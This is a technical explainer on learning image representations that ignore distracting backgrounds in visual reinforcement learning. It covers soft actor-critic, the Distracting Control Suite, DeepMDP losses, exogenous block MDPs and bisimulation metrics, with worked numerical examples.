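# Learning representations that ignore distractors in visual reinforcement learning: behavioural metrics and exogenous noise

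## How distracting backgrounds mislead an agent that learns from images

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In visual reinforcement learning, the agent works from camera images rather than exact measurements of its surroundings, so it also has to learn which parts of an image matter, and usually most of the image does not. A robot learning to walk needs to know where its legs are, but the street scene behind it doesn't affect whether it falls over. The street scene is a distractor, which is anything visible in the agent's observations that has no bearing on its task. Agents that walk well in front of a plain sky often fail when a video plays behind the same robot because of what their training rewards.

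### Observations, actions and rewards

At each time step the agent receives an observation $x$, chooses an action $a$, and gets back a number, the reward $r$, along with the next observation $x'$. The rule by which it chooses actions is its policy, written $\pi$. A good policy is one with a high return, the sum of all rewards from now on, in which a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks the later ones:

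$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 received 100 steps from now adds about 0.37 to the return. Outcomes are partly random, so agents work with expected returns. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) gives the two standard definitions. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and the action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$.

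"State" here means a full description of the situation, which for a robot is the positions and velocities of its joints. An agent that learns from images never receives the state. A single image does not show how fast a leg is moving, so most systems stack the last few frames into one observation.

### The encoder, the actor and the critic

Three colour frames of 84 by 84 pixels contain 63,504 numbers. A neural network called the encoder, $\phi$, turns them into a short vector $\phi(x)$, called the representation or latent state. *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (Yarats, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent in which this vector has 50 entries. Two smaller networks take this vector as input. The actor outputs the policy, and the critic estimates $Q$.

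The usual base for such agents is soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm from 2018. It keeps past transitions $(x, a, r, x')$ in a store, the replay buffer, and trains on random batches from it, so that each piece of experience serves many times. The critic learns by making its estimate agree with the reward it got plus its own estimate one step later:

$$J_Q = \Big(Q(\phi(x),a) - \big[\,r + \gamma\big(\bar Q(\phi(x'),a') - \alpha \log \pi(a'\mid\phi(x'))\big)\big]\Big)^2$$

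Here $a'$ is a fresh action from the current policy and $\bar Q$ is a slowly updated copy of the critic. The term with $\alpha$ is a bonus for acting unpredictably, which keeps the agent exploring. Leave the bonus aside and suppose the critic's estimate is 50, the reward 0.8 and the estimate for the next step 51. The target is then $0.8 + 0.99 \times 51 = 51.29$, and the loss is $1.29^2 \approx 1.66$. The actor, for its part, minimises

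$$J_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{\bar a \sim \pi}\big[\alpha \log \pi(\bar a\mid\phi(x)) - Q(\phi(x),\bar a)\big],$$

which shifts it towards actions that the critic scores highly while keeping some randomness.

Yarats and colleagues found that updating the encoder with the actor's loss did harm. The actor and critic share the encoder, so each of these updates also changed the critic's estimates, which the actor is trained to raise. They therefore updated the encoder with only the critic's loss, $J_Q$. In the basic agent, everything the encoder learns about images thus comes from rewards and the critic's own estimates of later rewards. SAC is still a strong base. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *V-Simba*, gave it a better network design and matched or beat the leading methods on 29 standard visual control tasks.

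### The DeepMind Control Suite

Most experiments on distractors start from the simulated bodies and tasks that *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018) introduced as a common benchmark for continuous control. In nearly all its tasks, the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1 and an evaluation episode lasts 1,000 steps, so undiscounted scores range from 0 to 1,000. According to *dm_control* (2020), which describes the software, a perfect 1,000 is usually out of reach, but anything below 800 is certainly sub-optimal. One of the bodies is the walker, a flat figure that the agent moves with six controls. Its walk task rewards an upright torso, a minimum torso height and forward speed.

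Even without distractors, reward alone gives an agent little information for learning to interpret images. Yarats and colleagues report that after 1,000 episodes of the walk task, SAC scored 974 when given the true joint positions and velocities, but 33 when given images. The images contained enough information for the task, since PlaNet, a method with additional prediction losses, scored 949 from pixels.

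### A walker in front of a video

*The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) replaces the sky behind these robots with real video footage. At the start of each episode, the software picks a random video and starting frame, then plays the video forwards or backwards, reversing whenever it reaches either end. The physics of the task is unchanged, and the walker's actions don't affect the footage.

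Data augmentation is the image-specific remedy for poor visual learning. The agent trains on randomly cropped or shifted copies of its images, so the encoder learns to ignore such changes. In Stone and colleagues' tests, random cropping raised SAC's score on the walk task from 228 to 762 when the background was plain sky.

With distractors, the cropping agent's score fell to 249 in the benchmark's "easy" setting and to 31 in the "medium" one. Those two settings also move the camera and change colours a little, so the video is not the only cause of the drop. Stone and colleagues measured the effect of the background separately, averaged over six tasks. The agent kept 75% of its clean score with four moving videos and 41% with still frames from the same videos. They suggest the moving backgrounds were probably easier because they show the agent a new distractor in every frame, while a still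 background changes only once per episode.

They also trained agents on the plain sky and blended in the footage only at test time. The best methods lost half their score before video made up a tenth of the blend. In the original suite, every change in the image comes from a change in the robot, so an encoder that responds to anything that changes can do as well in training as one that responds to the legs. The encoder's response to an unfamiliar background therefore depends largely on the weights that training happened to produce.

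Training with the video present creates a different problem, because the critic can learn coincidental links between the footage and the reward. Suppose the walker strides well in an episode where a red car crosses the screen. The critic can lower its loss on those transitions by using either the legs or the car, and nothing in $J_Q$ favours the legs. The footage is independent of the walker, so more data would weaken the link, but the buffer is finite and good strides are rare early in training. If the encoder uses some of its 50 numbers to represent red cars, those numbers give the actor meaningless input when a different video plays. Stone and colleagues found that adding more training videos improved scores on unseen footage at first, but the scores then levelled off.

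The effect is stronger when the background is actually correlated with success. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, rewarded them for moving right, and mapped which parts of the screen influenced their actions. The timer and scoreboard stood out, as did clouds, which slide backwards as the character runs forwards. An agent given only the scoreboard still reached the training target. When Song and colleagues blacked out the scoreboard during training, mean reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another.

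Song and colleagues also built a linear version that makes the ambiguity plain. The observation encodes the state $s$ twice, once as $W_c s$, which is the same in every level, and once as $W_\theta s$, which each level $\theta$ scrambles differently. On a single training level, a controller that puts weight $\beta$ on the stable part and $1-\beta$ on the scrambled part produces the same actions, and therefore the same reward, for every $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the controller works perfectly in training, but half of its control signal is meaningless in a new level. For a one-step form of the problem, they proved that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, cannot remove the scrambled component. In the full problem, the gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant dimensions.

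An agent can even create such correlations itself. *Bad Habits* (2023) describes how, once a policy settles into a routine, a timer or the agent's own posture can serve as a proxy for the state, because the routine always produces that cue and the state together.

### Why reconstructing the image does not solve it

If reward gives the encoder too little information to learn from, an obvious step is to add a richer training signal. An autoencoder does this with a second network, the decoder, which tries to rebuild the image from $\phi(x)$. The error in the rebuilt pixels trains the encoder. Yarats and colleagues added this loss to SAC, which then matched the best model-based methods of the time on six clean tasks. When they trained an encoder with this loss on the cheetah, another of the suite's robots, a linear map could recover joint positions and velocities from the latent state. The map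 recovered them much less accurately when the critic alone had trained the encoder.

A pixel loss gives every pixel equal weight, whether or not it matters to the task. Suppose the walker covers 700 of the 7,056 pixels in a frame. If errors are spread evenly, nine tenths of the loss comes from the background, and an encoder limited to 50 numbers lowers the loss fastest by using them to describe the background video. Echchahed and Castro list this as the common failure of reconstruction, and say it gets worse as the task-relevant part of the image gets smaller. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* with the example of a self-driving car, whose training would reward it for reproducing the leaves on the trees as faithfully as the traffic lights.

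Dreamer is a family of agents that learn a model of their environment and use it to improve their policy. Its training assumes that the current frame depends only on the latent state, so the latent state must carry forward anything from the past that helps to predict pixels, including which background video is playing and how far along it is.

Some evidence goes against the capacity argument. Yarats and colleagues added bouncing coloured balls behind the robots, and their autoencoder agent coped well, while PlaNet and another method that learns to predict the future did drastically worse. But a few balls can be described with few numbers. The capacity argument applies more strongly to backgrounds with a lot of detail, such as real footage.

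### State abstraction and the DeepMDP losses

The agent needs an encoder that separates situations that call for different behaviour and merges those that do not. State abstraction aims to do this by giving observations with the same consequences a single representation. *DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with the Atari game *Asteroids*, where the colours of the rocks vary at random and do not affect play. Two screens that differ only in those colours offer the same rewards for the same actions, now and later, so an ideal encoder maps both to the same vector. Any policy that takes this vector as input then ignores the colours. "The same consequences" can be defined precisely with a formal model of the noise, or measured by degree with a behavioural distance. *DeepMDP* takes a more direct approach and trains the encoder to predict the consequences.

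Their method, DeepMDP, has two losses. In the form that Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, use, they are

$$J_{\text{RP}} = \big(R_\kappa(\phi(x),a) - r\big)^2, \qquad J_{\text{ZP}} = -\log P_\nu\big(\bar\phi(x') \mid \phi(x), a\big).$$

The first loss is for reward prediction. A small network $R_\kappa$ predicts the reward from the latent state and the action, and the loss is its squared error. The second is for self-prediction. Another network, $P_\nu$, outputs a probability distribution over the next latent state, and the loss is low when the actual next latent state is likely under that distribution. The bar on $\bar\phi(x')$ means that training treats this target as fixed, so the encoder cannot lower the loss simply by moving the target towards the prediction. Luo and colleagues add both losses to SAC's own. Neither includes pixels, so neither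 gives the encoder a direct incentive to represent the video.

Self-prediction on its own has a trivial solution, in which the encoder maps every image to a vector of zeros. The next latent state is then perfectly predictable, but the representation contains no information about the image. Gelada and colleagues saw training drift towards this solution early on. The reward loss eventually reversed the drift, because predicting reward requires different representations for rewarding and unrewarding situations.

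They also proved what the two losses buy. Let $L_R$ and $L_P$ be the largest reward and transition errors anywhere, $d$ the distance between latent states, and $K$ a bound on how steeply values in the learned model change with that distance. Then for any two states,

$$|Q(s_1,a)-Q(s_2,a)| \le K\,d(\phi(s_1),\phi(s_2)) + \frac{2\,(L_R + \gamma K L_P)}{1-\gamma}.$$

If $\gamma = 0.99$, the transition predictions are perfect and the worst reward error is 0.01, then two states with the same latent vector can differ in value by at most 2, on a scale where the best possible value is 100. Giving the same vector to states whose values differ by more than that would raise the reward or transition loss.

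In experiments, the losses did more than this. Gelada and colleagues built a toy world in which an agent runs around one of four identical tracks and can never switch tracks. The learned representation contained almost no information about which track the agent was on, although the images differed. On Atari games, predicting the next latent state also helped a standard agent more than reconstructing the current frame or predicting the next frame.

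The bound, however, guarantees only that nearby latent states have similar values, not that two views of the same pose end up near each other. An encoder that kept the entire image would satisfy it too. On a web page about the study, also titled *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo gives a likely reason why self-prediction still filters in practice: the latent vector is much smaller than the image, so the encoder has to discard some information. What it discards depends partly on the distractor. Random flicker is unpredictable, so encoding it raises $J_{\text{ZP}}$ at every step. A familiar clip playing in order takes up room in the latent vector but doesn't raise $J_{\text{ZP}}$, because $P_\nu$ can learn to predict the clip's next frame just as it learns to predict the next position of the legs.

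## Describing the noise formally: the exogenous block MDP

A distractor video can be as predictable as a robot's walking leg, so telling the distractor from the robot requires a model of how the images are generated and which hidden variables affect which others.

The usual formal description of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state and action, and a transition function $T$, which gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

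### The block MDP

*Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (Du, Krishnamurthy et al., 2019) extended this model to agents that receive only rich observations such as images. The environment has a finite set of latent states $z$, which the agent never observes. After each action, the environment moves to the next latent state $z'$ with probability $T(z'\mid z,a)$ and generates an image $x$ from $q(x\mid z)$, where $z$ is now the current state. One latent state can generate many images, for instance because the camera sensor is noisy.

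Their central assumption is that no image can come from two different latent states:

$$\operatorname{supp} q(\cdot\mid z_1)\,\cap\,\operatorname{supp} q(\cdot\mid z_2)=\varnothing\quad\text{whenever } z_1\neq z_2.$$

The support, $\operatorname{supp}$, is the set of images that a latent state can generate. The images fall into separate blocks, one per latent state, hence the name block MDP, so some function maps every image to the latent state that generated it. If the blocks overlapped, the agent might have to remember earlier images to work out which state it is in. For the walker, $x$ therefore has to be the stack of recent frames.

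An agent that had this function could treat a problem with infinitely many images as one with a few states, and the amount of data it needs would grow only with the number of latent states. Du and colleagues admit that the assumption looks severe, but they point to earlier proofs that efficient learning requires it if the reward can depend on the latent state in any way.

In a block MDP, noise that the environment draws afresh at every step, such as sensor flicker, is part of $q(x\mid z)$. But when a duck crosses a pond, where it is now affects where it will be next, so its position has to be part of $z$, along with everything else in the scene that changes gradually.

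### Splitting the latent state in two

*Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (Efroni, Misra and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with an agent walking along a path beside a pond in a park. The agent needs to know its position on the path but can ignore the ducks, passers-by, swaying trees and changing light. Suppose the path has 10 positions and the background has 20 elements, each independently on or off. The block MDP then has $10\times 2^{20}=10{,}485{,}760$ latent states, but the task only requires distinguishing the 10 positions.

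Their exogenous block MDP (EX-BMDP) is a block MDP whose latent state has two parts, $z=(s,\xi)$, that start and evolve separately:

$$\mu(z)=\mu(s)\,\mu_\xi(\xi),\qquad T(z'\mid z,a)=T(s'\mid s,a)\,T_\xi(\xi'\mid\xi).$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states. The action $a$ does not appear in $T_\xi$, so the agent's actions don't affect the ducks, and $\xi$ does not appear in $T(s'\mid s,a)$, so the ducks don't change where an action takes the agent. Otherwise, the exogenous noise $\xi$ can take infinitely many values and follow any pattern over time.

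The image depends on both $s$ and $\xi$, and the block assumption now applies to the pair, so each image determines both. Luo and colleagues write the ideal encoder as $\phi^*=D\circ q^{-1}$, where $q^{-1}$ maps an image to its latent state $z$, and $D$ keeps $s$ and drops $\xi$. No agent has access to this oracle encoder, but it gives a definite standard for judging a learned one.

An agent loses nothing by using $\phi^*$ if the reward depends only on $s$ and the action. Efroni and colleagues prove this by working backwards from the end of an episode. Let $Q^*_h(x,a)$ be the highest expected total reward from step $h$ onwards. At the last step it equals the reward $R(s,a)$, which does not involve $\xi$. If it does not involve $\xi$ at step $h+1$, then at step $h$

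$$Q^*_h(x,a)=R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q^*_{h+1}(s',a')\,\underbrace{\sum_{\xi'}T_\xi(\xi'\mid\xi)}_{=\,1}.$$

The last sum is 1 whatever the ducks are doing, so $\xi$ drops out. Some optimal policy is therefore exo-free, meaning that it acts identically on all images that differ only in exogenous noise.

A policy that reacts to the noise can make $s$ and $\xi$ correlated. In an example from the same work, $s$ starts at 1 and $\xi$ is a fair coin flip that stays fixed for the episode. Action 1 switches $s$ to 0, and action 0 leaves it unchanged. If the policy takes action 1 exactly when $\xi=1$, then after one step $s$ is always the opposite of $\xi$, so the noise perfectly predicts the state in the agent's data even though the environment still satisfies both equations.

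Images alone also don't show which parts of the state are endogenous and which are exogenous. *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Saran et al., 2024) gives the example of a screen showing a grid of identical mazes, of which the agent controls one. Without a record of actions, nothing distinguishes that maze from the rest, so an encoder trained only on the video has to represent all of them. With nine mazes and 10 positions in each, there are a billion configurations to represent instead of 10.

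### Under-abstraction and over-abstraction

An encoder can differ from $\phi^*$ in two ways. Under-abstraction means giving different representations to observations with the same task-relevant state, such as views of the same spot on the path with and without a duck. Over-abstraction means giving the same representation to observations with different task-relevant states, such as views of two different spots on the path. An encoder that makes neither error achieves what Luo and colleagues call perfect denoising.

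Efroni and colleagues consider wrongly merging states more harmful to exploration than duplicating them needlessly. An agent that treats two places as one may visit only one of them and never find what lies beyond the other. Needless duplicates mostly waste data, though a million duplicates of each position would waste so much that this also counts as a failure.

HOMER is an example of a method with good guarantees that can under-abstract. Misra, Henaff and colleagues designed it for block MDPs in *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019). It collects transitions $(x,a,x')$ and makes imposters by replacing $x'$ with the next image from another transition. It then trains a classifier to tell real transitions from imposters, which is a form of noise-contrastive learning. The classifier receives the images only through a narrow encoder,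 so the encoder has to keep whatever helps with this task.

In the park, suppose the agent is equally likely to be at any of the 10 positions and its moves always succeed. An imposter shows the correct next position one time in ten, so if the encoder keeps only the position, a transition with a correct move is real with probability $1/(1+0.1)\approx 0.91$. If the 20 background elements stay fixed within an episode but vary between episodes, an imposter from another episode matches all of them about one time in a million. Comparing backgrounds then identifies nearly every imposter, and the agent's position adds almost no information. Efroni and colleagues prove that when the noise is fixed within each episode, HOMER's criterion separates every pair of latent states that differ in $\xi$, which here means 10.5 million abstract states.

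Their experiments support this. HOMER learned an accurate decoder on a two-step puzzle without exogenous noise, but its accuracy fell sharply with 100 slowly changing noise dimensions added. In a small grid world with five drifting ellipses drawn over the image, HOMER's decoder did no better than random guessing.

Misra, Saran and colleagues found something similar with encoders trained on video. They drew ten coloured diamonds over the images of a grid world and a shooting game, each moving along a predictable path. Agents with a contrastive encoder failed completely. Agents whose encoder had learned to predict future frames still succeeded, though with much lower scores in the grid world. When the diamonds in the grid world instead jumped to random places at every step, adding more of them only slightly lowered the frame-predicting agents' scores. For frame prediction, the amount of clutter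 matters less than whether it follows a pattern over time.

Autoencoders fail for a different reason, even when the noise is uncorrelated in time. In a counterexample from the HOMER paper, an observation is a string of $d$ bits, and the encoder may output one bit. The first bit of the observation is the state and the rest are fair coin flips. Suppose $d=21$ and the state bit is 1 in 90% of observations. An encoder that stores the state bit leaves 20 coin flips to guess, each with a mean squared error of 0.25, for a total of 5.00. An encoder that stores one of the coin flips leaves the other 19 and the state bit, whose error is $0.9\times0.1=0.09$, for a total of 4.84. The reconstruction loss is therefore lower for the encoder that stores noise. That encoder makes both errors, since it separates observations by a coin flip and merges the two states.

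An autoencoder's loss never compares one time step with the next, so noise that persists over time is no easier for it to ignore. In practice, autoencoders give mixed results even when there is no exogenous noise. Misra, Saran and colleagues found that without such noise they worked well in the shooting game but poorly in the grid world.

Some objectives instead discard too much information. Predicting the action taken between two consecutive images filters out the ducks but can merge distinct positions, and a distance based on rewards can merge all states until the agent finds its first reward.

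### How noise raises the Bellman rank

General theory about which problems are learnable might make it possible to do without an encoder. Much of that theory uses the Bellman rank. The Bellman error of a candidate value function is the difference between its prediction at one step and the reward plus its prediction at the next step. The average errors form a table with a row for each policy that could collect the data and a column for each candidate. The Bellman rank is the number of linearly independent rows in this table. If it is small, data from a few policies are enough to reveal the errors of every wrong candidate.

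Efroni and colleagues built an EX-BMDP in which this number grows with the number of values the noise can take. At each step after the first, the agent is in a good or a bad state, and it receives a reward of 1 only if it ends in the good state. The noise $\xi$ takes one of $d$ values, chosen at random, and stays fixed during the episode. Candidate $i$ has a policy that acts perfectly unless $\xi=i$, in which case it takes the wrong last action. Its value function wrongly predicts a reward of 1 in the bad state that follows. Only policy $i$ reaches that state with $\xi=i$, so the mistake shows up only in data collected by that policy. The table therefore has $1/d$ on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its rank is $d$.

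With the park's 20 elements held fixed, $d$ would be $1{,}048{,}576$, although the task has only two states at each step. An algorithm that searches by Bellman error may have to eliminate the candidates one at a time. All the wrong candidates react to the noise. If every candidate ignored $\xi$, the rank could not exceed the number of task-relevant states, but restricting the candidates this way already requires the oracle encoder. When the task-relevant dynamics are nearly deterministic, however, the amount of data needed by the same group's algorithm, PPE, does not grow with the number of noise states.

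### What the agent can influence and what matters to the task

Researchers use the same equations but define $s$ in two ways. Efroni and colleagues define it as the information the agent can manipulate. Their reward is a function of the whole observation, so it may depend on $\xi$. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) defines the reward the same way, and *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) describes $s$ as the minimal information needed to control the agent. Luo and colleagues define $s$ as the task-relevant state, and in their version the noise never affects the reward.

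Driving a car shows where the two readings differ:

| Part of the scene | Can the agent influence it? | Does it affect the reward? | Place if $s$ means control | Place if $s$ means relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car's speed | Yes | Yes | $s$ | $s$ |
| A traffic light | No | Yes | $\xi$ | $s$ |
| The radio display | Yes | No | $s$ | $s$, though irrelevant |
| Clouds | No | No | $\xi$ | $\xi$ |

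The radio display is a difficult case for the second reading. It does not affect the reward, but the agent can change it, and $T_\xi$ does not depend on actions. Strictly, the display therefore cannot be part of $\xi$, so $\phi^*$ keeps it.

The control reading suits exploration, which was Efroni and colleagues' purpose. They wanted to find, before any reward is known, a set of policies that together reach every state. No policy can change the traffic light, so policies that reach every value of $s$ as reliably as possible also reach every combination of $s$ and $\xi$ as reliably as possible. Once there is a reward that depends on the light, the agent returns to the full observation to learn it. An encoder that permanently discards $\xi$ before the agent learns to drive would be dangerous under this reading but harmless under the other.

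The same difficulty arises in world models, which learn to simulate the environment. In *Denoised MDPs*, Wang, Du and colleagues sort information by whether the agent can control it and whether it is relevant to reward, and count only information that meets both criteria as useful. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) argues that this tends to overlook uncontrollable factors that influence the reward, such as the traffic light. In *CausalDreamer*, Jha, Lukas and colleagues (2026) keep all four groups and predict the reward from both the controllable and uncontrollable groups that are relevant to it. Their model scored 14% higher than the pretrained world model it builds on in tasks without distractors, and its reward-relevant groups did not encode a change in the background.

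Under either reading, the equations do not determine $s$ uniquely. They still hold if we move one duck from $\xi$ into $s$, because the duck's part of $T(s'\mid s,a)$ need not depend on the action. Efroni, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information*, list this ambiguity among the main obstacles to learning. The useful $s$ is the smallest one that satisfies the equations.

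### Models in which exogenous variables matter

That work also studies the problem without images. In its ExoMDP, the agent directly observes $d$ variables, but only an unknown subset of at most $k$ responds to its actions and determines the reward. With 30 binary variables and $k=3$, a standard method must handle $2^{30}$ states, about a billion, while the relevant variables form only 8. Irrelevant variables therefore make learning harder even when there are no images to decode. The paper's algorithm, ExoRL, needs an amount of data that grows polynomially with the number of relevant states and only logarithmically with $d$.

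Other models let exogenous variables affect the agent. In *Learning Compact Models for Planning with Exogenous Processes*, Chitnis and Lozano-Pérez (2019) describe a model in which these variables can change both the reward and the agent's transitions. For example, a robot can ignore the weather when doing laundry but not when mowing the lawn. They prove that the agent can safely ignore a group of exogenous variables if the group does not affect the reward, does not affect the agent's transitions, and evolves independently of the exogenous variables that the agent keeps. The third condition is needed because a variable with no direct effect can still help predict one that matters, as a barometer reading helps predict rain. In an EX-BMDP with a task-relevant $s$, the noise meets all three conditions by definition.

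In a milder case, the reward is the sum of one part that depends on the agent's state and another that depends on exogenous variables. Chitnis and Lozano-Pérez describe earlier work by Dietterich and colleagues showing that the value function then splits in the same way. A policy that is optimal for the first part is also optimal overall, because the exogenous part changes the total reward but not which action is best.

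In operations research, "exogenous" often refers to the most important information. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) gives the example of a warehouse, where the agent cannot control customer demand, but demand determines how much stock remains. *Learning Advantage Function Surrogates via Convex Conjugate Matching* (2026) uses such a model because actions cannot alter demand, so a stored history of demand can test any ordering policy. In *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026) prove that in their setting the main part of the difficulty of learning depends only on the size of the exogenous state space, and that no algorithm can avoid this. In an EX-BMDP, the aim is to make the difficulty of learning independent of that size.

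### Where real scenes break the assumptions

Occlusion breaks the block assumption. If a passer-by hides the walker's left leg, two poses of that leg produce the same image, and no function of the image can recover the pose. *CF-JEPA* (2026), which splits the latent state into controllable and uncontrollable parts, reports that its split works for extraneous background but not for something that covers the task. Including earlier frames in the observation helps if the leg was visible in them.

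Low resolution has the same effect, since two nearby poses may fill the same pixels, but this often does little harm. Strictly speaking, the assumption fails even in the HOMER paper's experiments, which add Gaussian noise to the observations, because Gaussian noise gives every observation some probability under every state. With the stated variance of 0.1, even an ideal decoder would confuse two given states about once in 80 observations, yet HOMER still solved the problem. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions relaxed versions of the block MDP that only require the states to be statistically distinguishable.

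Camera motion fits the model if the camera moves independently of the agent and the robot stays in view, since the camera's position is then one more variable in $\xi$. A camera mounted on the robot is harder to model. If $\xi$ is the whole surroundings, a single view no longer determines it, which violates the block assumption for the noise. If $\xi$ is only the visible part, the agent's actions change it, which violates the assumption of factorised transitions.

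The transitions also fail to factorise when distractors react to the agent. Ducks that scatter when someone approaches follow $T_\xi(\xi'\mid\xi,s,a)$ instead of $T_\xi(\xi'\mid\xi)$. The optimal policy can still ignore them if they affect neither the reward nor the agent's movement, because their probabilities still sum to 1 in the equation for $Q^*_h$. But their behaviour carries information about the agent's actions, so an encoder that keeps whatever reveals the actions may also keep the ducks. The sliding clouds in *Sonic the Hedgehog* are distractors of this kind.

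A distractor can be correlated with reward in several ways, only some of which violate the model. If the noise changes the reward, it breaks the requirement that $R$ depend only on $s$ and $a$. If the robot starts in easier positions whenever a certain video plays, the initial distribution no longer factorises. The model still holds if a red car happens to cross the screen during a good stride, or if the agent creates a correlation by reacting to the noise. In these last two cases, the oracle encoder exists and ignoring the noise is still optimal, but the training data contain a link between the distractor and reward that is absent from the environment.

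## Choosing a distance that is zero between views of the same state

An agent cannot check directly whether its encoder merges the same images as the oracle encoder $\phi^*$, but it observes rewards, its own actions and what happens next. A behavioural metric uses these to define a distance between observations. It is useful against distractors if it assigns distance zero to two views of the same task-relevant state $s$, such as one spot on the park path with and without a duck. Whether it does so depends on how it handles the choice of action and the randomness of what follows.

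### Bisimulation relations

Behavioural metrics start from bisimilarity, a yes-or-no test of whether two states behave the same way. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup trace it to concurrency theory, the study of processes that run side by side, in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012, first published in 2004). In concurrency theory, two states are bisimilar if each can match every transition of the other and the states they reach are again bisimilar.

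In a Markov decision process, a bisimulation relation sorts observations into classes. Any two observations $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the same class must satisfy, for every action $a$ and every class $C$,

$$R(x_1,a)=R(x_2,a),\qquad \sum_{x'\in C}P(x'\mid x_1,a)=\sum_{x'\in C}P(x'\mid x_2,a),$$

where $P(x'\mid x,a)$ is the probability that the next observation is $x'$. The second condition compares probabilities of reaching a class, not of reaching a particular image. A view with a duck and a view without one may never lead to the same next image, but they can still lead to the same class equally often.

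Putting every image in a class of its own also satisfies the definition, so the useful relation is the largest one, which has the fewest classes. To find it, we start with all observations in a single class and keep splitting any class whose members break a condition. If moves on the park path always succeed and the only reward is for stepping forward from position 10, the last one, the first split separates position 10 from the rest. The second separates position 9, because it is the only remaining position from which "forward" leads to the class of position 10. Splits never separate images that differ only in background, so after nine splits there are ten classes, each containing one position with all $2^{20}$ backgrounds.

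The largest bisimulation relation can merge more than $\phi^*$ does. In the driving example, $\phi^*$ keeps the radio display, but two views of the road that differ only in the display are bisimilar because they give the same rewards and lead to the same classes. Merging them is over-abstraction by the strict definition, although it doesn't reduce the reward the driver can earn.

A more practical problem is that the conditions require exact equality. If one observation leads to a rewarding class with probability 0.50 and another with probability 0.51, they are not bisimilar, and the relation treats them like any other mismatched pair. Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, calls such relations brittle, especially when the probabilities are estimated from data. Even if both true probabilities are 0.5, 100 trials from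 each observation will give equal estimates only about 6% of the time.

Ferns and colleagues therefore replaced the relation with a distance that is zero exactly for bisimilar pairs and grows smoothly as their rewards and transition probabilities become more different. This distance is a pseudometric, meaning that it is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality but can be zero between different observations, as it should be when they are views of the same state.

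### Couplings and the Wasserstein distance

Measuring a difference in rewards is easy: take the absolute value. The harder part is comparing two probability distributions over next observations.

One simple option is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes. It fails when distractors persist. If the duck is still there at the next step, no image can follow both the view with the duck and the view without it, so the distance is 1, its maximum, even if the agent ends up in the same place.

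The 1-Wasserstein distance also takes into account how far apart the outcomes are. Think of the first distribution as piles of sand and the second as holes of the same total size. Moving a grain costs its amount times the distance $d$ it travels, and the Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan that fills the holes. A plan of this kind is called a coupling. Formally, a coupling $\mu$ is a joint distribution over pairs $(x_1',x_2')$ in which $x_1'$ on its own follows the first distribution, $P_1$, and $x_2'$ on its own follows the second, $P_2$. Then

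$$W_1(d)(P_1,P_2)=\min_{\mu}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x_1',x_2')\sim\mu}\big[d(x_1',x_2')\big].$$

Suppose two outcomes, left and right, are at distance 1. The first distribution gives them probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, and the second gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The coupling with the smallest expected distance moves 0.1 of the probability from left to right and leaves the rest where it is, so $W_1=0.1$. Another coupling draws the two outcomes independently. They then differ with probability $0.5\times0.6+0.5\times0.4=0.5$, so the expected distance is 0.5. Independent draws would also give 0.5 if both distributions had probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, even though $W_1$ would then be 0.

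The Wasserstein distance, unlike total variation, can ignore the duck, because moving probability between two images that are already at distance zero adds nothing to it. *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) lists seven names for this distance, including the Kantorovich metric and the earth mover's distance.

### The bisimulation metric

The bisimulation metric combines the two differences and takes the worst case over actions:

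$$d^\sim(x_1,x_2)=\max_{a}\Big(|R(x_1,a)-R(x_2,a)|+\gamma\,W_1(d^\sim)\big(P(\cdot\mid x_1,a),P(\cdot\mid x_2,a)\big)\Big).$$

Ferns and colleagues weight the two terms separately. The weights used here, 1 and $\gamma$, are the common choice in later work and give the distance in units of reward.

The metric appears on both sides of the equation, so it can be computed iteratively, starting with all distances at zero. Each round computes the right-hand side for every pair and uses the results as the new distances, which multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, no distance can exceed 10, so 44 rounds bring every distance within 0.1 of its final value. The pair with probabilities 0.50 and 0.51 ends up $0.9\times0.01=0.009$ apart if its rewards match and the two possible outcomes are at distance 1.

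In *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012), the same group proved that a metric of this form also exists when the state space is infinite, as a space of images may be, and that it is still zero exactly when two states are bisimilar.

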